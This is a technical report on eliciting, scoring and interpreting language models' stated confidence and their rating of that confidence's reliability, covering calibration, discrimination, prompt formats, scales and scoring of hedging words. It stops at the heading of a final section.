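# First-order and second-order confidence in language models: how to elicit it, score it and judge what it shows

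## What first-order and second-order confidence mean

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text piece by piece. Its answers tend to read equally well whether they are right or wrong, so readers have trouble telling a solid answer from a guess. One easy remedy is to ask the model how confident it is. Researchers have studied these confidence reports for several years, mostly to find out how well they predict errors. Far fewer have asked how far the confidence itself deserves trust.

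Suppose we ask a model what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it correctly answers 1932. In a follow-up prompt, we ask how likely that answer is to be correct, and the model gives 85%. This reported probability is its first-order confidence. We then ask in another prompt how reliable that 85% is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model gives 70. This reported reliability is its second-order confidence. We call a prompt used to elicit second-order confidence a reliability prompt.

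The 85% is the model's confidence in its answer, and the 70 is its rating of how reliable that 85% is. In principle, one can change without the other. If asked whether a fair coin will land heads, a model should give 50% and rate that 50% as very reliable. If asked whether some village footbridge opened before 1900, it might also give 50%, but a low reliability rating would make sense because the number is little more than a guess.

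People make the same kind of judgement about themselves. Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, describe a student who feels sure of having done well in an exam. If the student knows that their feelings about exams are a poor guide, that feeling should not lead them to study less for the next one. Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, add a practical reason for the extra judgement. An observer can have low confidence because there was little to see or because their own senses are noisy. Looking for more information helps only in the first case, and the confidence rating alone does not show which case applies.

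It is less clear whether the extra report adds anything in practice. In *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023) had 36 people judge which of two squares held more dots, rate their confidence as low or high, and then rate their certainty about that confidence rating as low or high. When the certainty rating was high, the confidence ratings used almost all the information available in the task (0.96, where 1 means all of it). When it was low, they used about half (0.46). But the same people also did the task with a single four-point confidence scale, and when the researchers regrouped those ratings into the same categories, they got nearly identical figures, 0.98 and 0.45. In that task, then, the certainty rating worked like extra points on the confidence scale. The wording probably contributed, because people who had given a high confidence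 rating had to say whether they were certain or merely had a strong feeling, which is close to asking how confident they were. A language model that reports "85%, very reliable" could likewise mean 95%.

### What a self-assessment layer has to do

A self-assessment layer is a part of a system that judges the system's own output and lets the judgement affect what happens next. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. The meta-level monitors the object-level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending back information that starts, continues or stops an activity. Psychologists call this arrangement metacognition.

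In the bridge example, producing "1932" is object-level work, and the 85% and the 70 are attempts at monitoring. Control is the decision to show the answer, look it up or decline to give one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual plan, which is to show high-confidence content directly and check, qualify or withhold the rest. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a clinical system that should answer "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key patient information is missing, so that the case goes to a clinician. A second-order report could refine such rules. Low confidence with high reliability might justify declining at once, while doubtful reliability is a reason to check the answer even when confidence is high.

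Monitoring is also possible without control. Nelson and Narens compare it to a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history, and a confidence score that nobody acts on is similar. In a prompted layer, the control is usually outside the model, in software that compares the score with a threshold or in a person who reads it.

Builders often ask a model for its confidence because they cannot access its token probabilities, the probabilities it computes for each next piece of text. Meyer and colleagues point out that stated confidence comes through the same text interface as the answer, so it is available even for closed models, whose token probabilities and internal activations stay with the company that runs them. Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model states in its output, as a number or a named category. For instance, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use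 Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. A model can also express confidence through hedges, words such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken the commitment to a claim.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes verbal reports that communicate an estimate produced by another method from those that produce and communicate the estimate at once. A prompted report is the second kind, so the 85% need not reflect any separate measurement. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent evidence that verbal confidence and the confidence implicit in a model's answer probabilities are separable signals, each with its own influence on behaviour. Treating the stated number as a direct measure of the model's internal confidence is therefore a mistake,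 or at least an assumption that needs testing.

Nelson and Narens treated people's introspective reports as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts. An early astronomer, by contrast, took the view through the telescope to be accurate. They also insisted that inaccurate reports matter, because people act on them. In one experiment they describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. A layer that skips a check because of an unjustified confidence of 85% fails in the same way.

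### Which order is which

Psychologists usually treat the answer itself as first-order. Recht and colleagues call the observer's choice the first-order decision, confidence in that choice second-order, and a judgement of that confidence third-order. Zheng and colleagues call these Type-1, Type-2 and Type-3, and also call the last "meta-metacognition". Writers on language models have partly adopted this numbering. In *AwarenessBench*, a set of tests for language models, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%, and note that some literature calls the skill of matching the two "second-order metacognition". A search for "second-order" will therefore return many studies of ordinary confidence in an answer.

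In this report, first-order confidence is a model's confidence in its answer, and second-order confidence is its confidence in that first-order estimate. We start numbering at the confidence because a builder who works with prompts has to distinguish these two estimates and doesn't need to number the answer.

| Usage | The answer | Confidence in the answer | Reliability of that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
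| Terms used here | answer | first-order confidence | second-order confidence |
| Recht and colleagues | first-order | second-order | third-order |
| Zheng and colleagues | Type-1 | Type-2, metacognitive | Type-3, meta-metacognitive |
| Li and colleagues | answer | meta-evaluation, or "second-order metacognition" | no term |

Two other uses of "second-order" do not fit in the table. In work on imprecise probability, it describes uncertainty about a probability. Someone might give both a fair coin and a badly bent one a 50% chance of heads, but doubt that figure only for the bent coin. Such uncertainty is closely related to reliability, though a model could attach a narrow range of 80 to 90% to its 85% and still be badly overconfident. Sherman and Seth use "second-order uncertainty" in a related way, for how unsure an observer is about the noise in their own perception.

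Neuroscience uses "first-order" and "second-order" in a largely unrelated sense, to describe how confidence is computed. In a first-order account of language models, stated confidence is simply a readout of the token probabilities that selected the answer (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026). In a second-order account, like the one Fleming and Daw (2017) proposed for people in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, a separate computation evaluates the decision. A second-order mechanism might well produce what this report calls first-order confidence.

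There is little research on second-order confidence in the sense used here. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, whether language models have the meta-metacognitive ability found in people "has yet to be studied".

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be good in at least two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. For example, someone who reports 75% confidence on many questions is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

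A model's confidence can be well calibrated without helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. A model that answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 25 errors. Another model might get the same 75 right but report 40% whenever it is right and 30% whenever it is wrong. Its confidence is far too low overall, but a threshold of 35% separates all the errors from the correct answers.

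Real results are less extreme but show the same split. Meyer and colleagues put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and then asked it, in a separate call, for the probability that each answer was true. The average probability was 0.776, but the model had answered 90.9% of the questions correctly, so it was clearly underconfident. Its discrimination was still high. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, counting ties as half, though this figure is rough because only nine answers were wrong. Steyvers and Peters report the more familiar pattern of overconfidence in a much older model, GPT-3.5, on multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.778 on the same measure of discrimination.

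Poor calibration is easier for a developer to correct than confidence that never varies. If graded answers to similar questions show that a model is right 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the developer can read its "90%" as 75%. But when a model reports the same confidence for every answer, adjusting that number can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Calibration and the ability to pick out errors are both properties of a collection of answers. The bridge did open in 1932, but one correct answer does not show that 85% was the right number, just as one wrong answer would not have shown that it was wrong. The question "how reliable is that 85%?" is therefore odd, because reliability makes full sense only over many reports. It is also ambiguous, since "reliable" could mean well calibrated or good at picking out errors. Sherman and Seth made the question concrete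 for their participants by framing each trial as an exam, collecting a predicted grade, and asking on which of two exams the predicted grade better matched the real one.

### Factual and faithful calibration

The calibration discussed so far is factual calibration, which compares a model's confidence with the truth. Faithful calibration is instead agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of the model's own certainty, made without asking the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) notes that expressed confidence can be hedged wording or a number.

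*MetaFaith* (2025) illustrates the idea with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961," which makes two claims and expresses the birth year less decisively. If the model gives 1961 every time it is asked, the "possibly" is unfaithful, even though the year is right. If a model gives 1934 for the bridge on every attempt and states it flatly, the answer is faithful but wrong. If its attempts vary among 1930, 1932 and 1934 and it flatly states 1932, the answer is correct but the tone misrepresents the model's uncertainty.

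Factual and faithful calibration can differ widely. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on a set of very hard expert questions. It got 11% right. Their estimates of its average intrinsic confidence in its reasoning steps ran from 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the method. If its wording had matched any of these estimates perfectly, it would have sounded fairly confident while reasoning towards mostly wrong answers. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer needs factual calibration, while faithful calibration matters when the reported confidence is used to learn about the model.

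The usual way to estimate intrinsic confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten attempts give 1932, the estimate is 0.7. The intuition, described in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers. Steyvers and Peters point to a similar theory of human confidence, in which certainty comes from the consistency of the answers that come to mind. For long reasoning, Gani and colleagues adapt the method to individual steps. They keep the question and all earlier steps fixed, generate ten continuations from that point, and take the fraction that a judge finds consistent with the original step.

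The result is still only an estimate. With ten samples, seven agreements are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Whoever runs the test also has to set the amount of randomness and decide whether "March 1932" and "1932" are the same answer. Methods meant to measure the same thing also disagree. On those expert questions, Gani and colleagues got 0.70 for QwQ-32B from repeated samples, 0.61 from token probabilities, and 0.82 from a method that combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states, all for the same reasoning. The scale is partly a choice too, since for the token-probability method they divide a raw score by eight and cut it off at 0 and 1. They call intrinsic confidence an "estimator-dependent proxy", which seems right, so a finding that a model is unfaithful may depend as much on the estimator as on the model.

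Agreement between samples also doesn't mean that an answer is true. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each of their trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. The study is small, but the reason for the repetition is fairly clear, since a model that has learned something false will keep repeating it. On these questions, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, scoring 0.956 against 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 against 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5.

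## Asking a model for a confidence number

The instruction "Say how confident you are" leaves several choices unspecified. The question can come before or after the model answers, in the same conversation or a new one. The reply can be a percentage, a mark out of 20 or a phrase such as "almost certain". These versions do not all measure the same thing. The table gives a short prompt for each of the main versions, and a builder can combine several of them.

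| Variant | Sample prompt | What the reply measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | "Do not answer yet. How likely are you to get this question right, from 0 to 100%?" | A forecast based on the question alone |
| With the answer | "Answer the question, then give the probability that your answer is right." | Confidence in an answer the model has just written in the same reply |
| Follow-up message | "What is the probability that the answer you just gave is right?" | Confidence in an answer that can no longer change |
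| Fresh context | "Question: when did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? Proposed answer: 1932. How likely is this to be right?" | A judgement of an answer with no sign of who gave it |
| Several candidates | "Give your four best guesses, with a probability for each." | How the model divides its confidence among rival answers |
| Named classes | "How sure are you? Choose one: almost certain, likely, even chance, unlikely, almost no chance." | A rank, which still needs converting into a number |
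| Second pass | "Here are a question, some reasoning and an answer. Find the flaws, then say how likely the answer is to be right." | How well the written reasoning stands up to review |

### From trained confidence to prompted confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to get a language model to express calibrated confidence in words. They did not expect a prompt to be enough, so they trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own arithmetic answers, each paired with a target confidence equal to the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. This method was rough, since a correct answer like "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications.

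"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic. The skill carried over, but unevenly. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the mean squared error between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.220. The error was much higher for the probability GPT-3 assigned to the text of its answer (0.374) and for a constant guess (0.341). On multiplication and division, however, the stated probability (0.155) was no better than a constant guess (0.153), and the answer probability beat both (0.104).

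A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that some models could do this with no extra training. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, all tuned on human feedback. Most of these models did not expose their token probabilities, so the paper compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. People often cite the result, inaccurately, as "stated confidence beats token probabilities".

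The main score was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4's gap was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampling. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, stated confidence again had the smaller gap, 0.350 against 0.445, but 0.350 is still very large. Claude 1 did slightly worse with stated confidence than with sampling on two of the three question sets.

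*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) was less encouraging. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, cite it as finding that models without built-in reasoning are generally poorly calibrated. They tested four early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. These were typically overconfident too, often reporting more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

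Researchers have since returned to training, with a better target. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to its stated confidence *p*, with 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the real chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

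A builder who only has a text interface cannot train the model this way, and usually cannot find out whether its developer did. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of them reported calibration, so the builder has to measure it.

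### Before, with or after the answer

Asking for confidence before the answer makes sense when the aim is to decide whether the model should attempt the question. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried this on hard questions in *Beyond Confidence*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, 32.2% of its answers were correct, and 35.2% were correct when the prompt also told it to consider its confidence first. The extra instruction raised GPT-5.2 mini's score only from 44.8% to 45.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 52.5% to 52.8%.

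Gemini's ratings before the task helped predict which questions it would get right, but its decisions to decline questions did not match those ratings. This is a good reason to collect the number and let software apply the threshold, instead of asking the model to decide as well.

A forecast cannot show that a particular answer went wrong, though, so most layers need a confidence number that comes after the answer. The simplest way to get one is to ask for the answer and the number in the same reply. Tian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 against asking for the number in a follow-up message. On trivia, the calibration error was 0.068 with one reply and 0.131 with a follow-up. On science questions, it was 0.234 with one reply and 0.340 with a follow-up. The follow-up confidence was also somewhat worse at ranking answers. This is evidence against asking later, but it comes from one old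 model, and on trivia the difference disappeared when the prompt asked for two guesses instead of one.

When a prompt asks for an answer and a confidence number in one reply, the request for confidence can change the answer because it is already in the input while the model writes. Asking for the number in a follow-up avoids this, but the model may then solve the problem again before giving a number, as a later section discusses.

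Asking for confidence in a fresh context removes the earlier conversation. This matters because chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, according to earlier work reported by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. A neutral label such as "proposed answer" might remove some of that bias. Meyer and colleagues used a separate call in the trivia study described earlier, and DeepSeek Flash was underconfident. The fresh context may have contributed, but they did not run the same questions in one conversation for comparison, so their results don't show whether it did.

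A model can also be asked to flag doubt while it is still reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever a step looked unreliable, so that a system could look up the missing fact before the model settled on an answer. Together with a small classifier that read the model's internal activations, the marker triggered a lookup for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. The low figure before training suggests that prompting alone would not work well.

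### Having a second pass review the reasoning

A fresh context also loses the reasoning behind the answer, but Mei and colleagues put it back. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini each answered a question and stated their confidence. A new session of the same model then received the question, the written reasoning and the answer, and stated its own confidence but could not change the answer. One review prompt was neutral, another told the model to find flaws in the reasoning, and a third did the same but left out the earlier confidence.

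On average across the models, the neutral review slightly increased calibration error. Both fault-finding reviews reduced it, most on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model scored below 40%. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse because it became more confident after reviewing its work. The share of its confidence reports between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

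For example, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both got one chemistry question wrong, with confidences of 95 and 90. After the neutral review, o3-mini stayed at 95, but it dropped to 75 when asked to look for flaws, or to 80 when that prompt left out its first confidence number. Claude found nothing seriously wrong with its reasoning and went up to 95 under all three prompts.

Mei and colleagues scored calibration, not discrimination, so their results don't show that fault-finding helps some models notice their errors. If a model is overconfident on hard questions, a review that lowers confidence by 15 points on every answer, right or wrong, will improve its calibration. The results on StrategyQA, an easier set, fit this explanation, since the fault-finding review that left out the earlier confidence slightly increased calibration error there. Anyone who adds such a review should check whether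 it lowers confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones.

The reviewed number is still first-order confidence, because it is about the answer.

### Several guesses, and more reasoning

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, so Tian and colleagues asked models for four guesses instead of one. Calibration error on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.201 to 0.056 for GPT-4.

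These improvements are big, but they are mostly in the level of the numbers. Tian and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's ability to rank its safer answers first by how accuracy rises as the model answers fewer questions. That score rose only from 0.744 to 0.763 on science, and it fell from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. When they used graded answers to fit a one-parameter correction to the single-guess confidences, GPT-3.5's science error dropped from 0.234 to 0.084, most of the way to the result with four guesses.

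Asking for extra guesses can also do harm. Mei and colleagues asked their reasoning models for five guesses. Calibration improved for three of the models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became less accurate and less well calibrated.

Asking a model to reason step by step before giving its confidence seems to make little difference. None of the versions Tian and colleagues tried noticeably improved GPT-3.5's calibration. For reasoning models, Mei and colleagues found hardly any difference between prompt formats on average, presumably because those models reason anyway.

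The amount of reasoning affected calibration. Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut calibration error by 5.5%. But on questions that the models got wrong at every setting, more reasoning made them more confident in the wrong answer, and calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. A confidence of 90% may therefore mean different things at different settings.

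### Which scale to offer

Most prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that range. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

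Dai and Wang then changed the scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They tried finer and coarser scales starting at 0, scales with a higher minimum (20, 40 or 60 up to 100), and unusual ranges such as 14 to 86. Their main score was the M-ratio, the share of the task's available information that the confidence ratings use. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
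|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 3–38 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale worked best for every model, including a seventh, Llama 3 8B, added for this comparison. Raising the minimum to 60 made the reports much worse. The models kept giving numbers near 100 instead of spreading their reports over the new range, where 60 meant no confidence. With the 3–38 scale, 21% of Qwen3-30B's replies fell clearly outside the range, and all six models still gave multiples of five more than half the time. The models seem to be producing familiar confidence numbers more than rating their confidence on the scale in the prompt.

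The case against unusual ranges is strong, but the case for 0–20 over 0–100 is weaker than the table suggests because Dai and Wang used a nonstandard M-ratio. The standard ratio compares confidence with performance on the task itself. They calculated both halves from the confidence numbers, after dividing them into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. With a cutoff of 0.9, only a 10 counts as high on a 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 do on a 0–20 scale, so some of the advantage could come from where the cutoff falls. They leave an analysis across all possible cutoffs to future work.

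Their calibration results need similar caution because the size of the improvement depends on how the answers are grouped. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale reduced calibration error from 0.082 to 0.054 when they sorted answers into confidence ranges of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each group had the same number of answers.

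Still, a 0–20 scale loses little precision. Each step equals five percentage points, and at least 89% of every model's reports on the 0–100 scale were already multiples of five.

Models can report confidence in phrases about as well as in numbers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced a 1–10 scale with ten phrases and compared the two sets of confidence ratings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the ratings scored 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. The difficult part is turning a phrase into a probability, because what "likely" means to people is a poor guide to how often a model is right when it picks that word. Tian and colleagues first assigned probabilities using a survey of what 123 people took each phrase to mean. When they used GPT-3.5's actual accuracy for each phrase instead, its calibration error on science questions fell from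 0.166 to 0.064.

### Asking about effort instead

Asking a model for other self-ratings may be more useful than asking for its confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models work through 38 tasks, from coding and chess to moral judgement, and rate each attempt from 1 to 10 in seven ways. Three ratings concerned competence: how much effort the model had made, how well it had understood the problem, and how able it was to solve it. Three concerned feelings and goals, such as how pleasant the task had been. The seventh rating, confidence, always came last.

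The best single rating usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, its AUROC was higher by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. The best rating was usually effort or ability, and low effort went with right answers. The ratings of feelings were of little use.

The competence ratings' advantage over confidence looks real, but somewhat smaller than those averages. They compare confidence with whichever rating turned out best, while a developer has to choose a rating in advance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also pooled many kinds of task, so a rating could score well by separating easy tasks from hard ones without identifying the errors within any one task. When they split the results by subject, though, effort was still the rating that most often performed best.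 The competence ratings also kept most of their predictive value after adjustment for response length and an outside rating of task difficulty.

Effort ratings did best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ratings of confidence and ability more often did best when the model only had to recall a fact. This seems sensible because recalling a wrong fact need not take more effort than recalling a right one.

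Combining the seven ratings only helps when there are graded answers to train on. A plain average did worse than confidence alone, but a classifier trained on graded answers did better than confidence alone by 5 to 17 points of AUROC, depending on the models and tasks.

### A default protocol

For a layer that will later ask about reliability as well, a reasonable starting point is:

1. Get the answer with the prompt the product will actually use. Do not mention confidence. Store the answer.
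2. In the next message of the same conversation, ask: "What is the probability that your answer is correct? Reply with one integer from 0 to 20, where 0 means certainly wrong, 10 means an even chance and 20 means certainly correct."
3. Divide the reply by 20 and keep the original text. Record a missing or out-of-range number as missing.
4. If the task needs reasoning, ask for effort from 1 to 10 in a separate copy of the conversation, so that neither rating affects the other. Store it in its own column.
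5. On a sample of graded questions, also try asking for the answer and confidence in one reply, and asking in a fresh context. Switch if one of them is clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The main reason to ask for confidence in a separate message is to keep the answers fixed, so that different confidence prompts, and later different reliability prompts, can be tested on exactly the same answers. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that this may make the confidence numbers somewhat less accurate, so the comparison should also include asking for the answer and confidence in a single reply.

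The prompt defines 0, 10 and 20 because "no confidence", the label Dai and Wang used for the bottom of their scales, is ambiguous. It could mean that the answer is certainly wrong or that it is a pure guess, which would be right a quarter of the time on a question with four options. Asking for one integer also prevents some replies that give a range or a decimal, which made up about 8% of responses in Dai and Wang's pilot runs when the prompt did not ask for an integer. None of the studies above tested this exact wording, so it needs a pilot.

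Asking the model for several guesses or a fault-finding review is left out because the clearest benefit of both was to lower inflated confidence numbers, and a correction fitted to graded answers can do much of that with less computation. The correction will only hold for the setup it was fitted on, so the log should include the model version, the full prompt and the reasoning setting, and the calibration should be checked again if any of them changes.

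## Turning hedging language into a confidence score

Many answers contain unprompted confidence reports, in words such as "probably" or "I think". In a log of old answers, these words may be the only confidence reports available. They are harder to score than a phrase chosen from a list of ten, because a model writing freely can use any phrase, combine several, or hedge only some of the claims in a sentence.

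### From a sentence to a number

The first step in scoring is to separate the claims from the hedges. In the reply "The Sydney Harbour Bridge is a steel arch, and it almost certainly opened in 1932," only the second claim has a hedge. *MetaFaith* uses a second language model for this step, with worked examples in the prompt. A reply that names two possible episodes of a television series counts as two claims, and a refusal counts as none.

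Refusals need their own category. The scoring prompt in *MetaFaith* gives them the top mark for decisiveness, presumably because a sentence like "There is not enough information" contains no hedging. A layer that used this mark as a confidence score would rate "I don't know" as one of its most confident answers.

The next step is to find the markers, the words and phrases that express how sure the writer is. A plain text search finds "possible" inside "impossible" and "certain" inside "not certain", so *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* subtracts such cases from its counts. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead used a small language model to find the markers. In 300 samples that they checked by hand, 97% of the markers it reported were correct, and it missed none. They also counted the lack of a hedge as a marker,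 which greatly affects their results.

When a sentence contains several markers, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, average the markers' values, because research on listeners suggests that people do the same. In their table of human ratings, "I think it's" has a value of 0.63 and "very likely" has 0.85, so "I think it's very likely" gets 0.74. Liu and Cohan discard such sentences.

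Averaging can blur the distinction between the two orders of confidence. In the same table, "sure" has a value of 0.83, but "I could be mistaken but I'm sure it's" has only 0.64. The added words express doubt about the speaker's own certainty, which is close to a second-order report. People nevertheless take them to mean that the answer is less likely to be right. The certainty ratings in the dot experiment by Zheng and colleagues similarly acted like extra points on the confidence scale.

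The last step is to give the marker a value. The table shows four ways to do this for the sentence "It is almost certain that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932."

| Method | Where the value comes from | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | A list of strong and weak markers | 1 or 0, depending on where the list puts "almost certain" | Whether the wording is strong or weak |
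| Human table | The average probability people give the phrase | 0.92 | What a reader will believe |
| Judge model | A second model's rating of how decisive the sentence is | 0.93 | What a reader will believe |
| Model's own usage | What happens when this model uses the phrase | 0.68 for GPT-4o on science questions | How likely the answer is to be right |

The scores differ because one measures how readers interpret the sentence and the other measures how often GPT-4o is right when it uses the phrase. A reader will probably take the sentence to mean a chance of more than 90%, but GPT-4o's accuracy with the phrase is lower.

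### Word lists and human ratings

A word list is easy to use, but it misses many hedges. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence and checked the English ones against a published list of hedge terms. Only 67.5% of these contained a term from the list. Some of the others were confident answers that contained no hedges, but models also hedge in ways that no list includes.

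Human ratings can replace the strong and weak labels with probabilities. Duan and colleagues combined four earlier studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The probabilities range from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite".

People vary widely around these averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Their interpretation also depends on the subject. For example, they take "possible" to mean a higher probability for a risk of deafness than for an equally common risk of insomnia.

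Terranova and colleagues therefore gave each phrase a range. They asked up to ten native speakers in each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that the AI seemed to have in an answer, then fitted a probability curve to the replies. The average range for English was 0.39 to 0.61. For a new phrase, they estimate confidence from the most similar phrases that people have already rated. The estimated averages were off by 0.075, compared with 0.152 and 0.183 for two language models trained to do the same job.

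Ratings differed by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident wordings, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. Part of the difference may arise because GPT-5 mini wrote separate answers in each language and may not have made them equally cautious. Either way, a table of confidence scores for English hedges is a poor guide to hedges in Japanese.

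### A judge model

A judge model can score a whole sentence, including phrases that aren't in any table. *MetaFaith* uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how assertive a sentence is, from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, both for short answers containing a known hedge and for 800 longer texts.

The result depends heavily on the judge's prompt. *MetaFaith* compared its prompt with one from an earlier study, using answers rewritten to contain common hedges.

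| Hedge | Typical human rating | *MetaFaith* judge | Earlier judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost no chance" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| "Unlikely" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| "Probably" | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The word "assertive" is ambiguous, which may explain why the earlier judge's scores for the first two rows look absurd. "There is almost no chance that the bridge opened in 1950" is very assertive but expresses very low confidence in 1950. Prompts should therefore have the judge rate how likely the writer thinks the claim is, instead of how strongly the sentence is worded.

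The close match also makes the newer judge look slightly better than it is, because five of the 16 hedges compared, including "probably", appear in scored examples in the judge's own prompt. One of those examples has the wrong score. It says there is little chance that anyone other than a named writer directed a certain film, which expresses high confidence that the writer directed it, but it is scored 0.129. Anyone who reuses the prompt should correct that score.

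### The model's own usage

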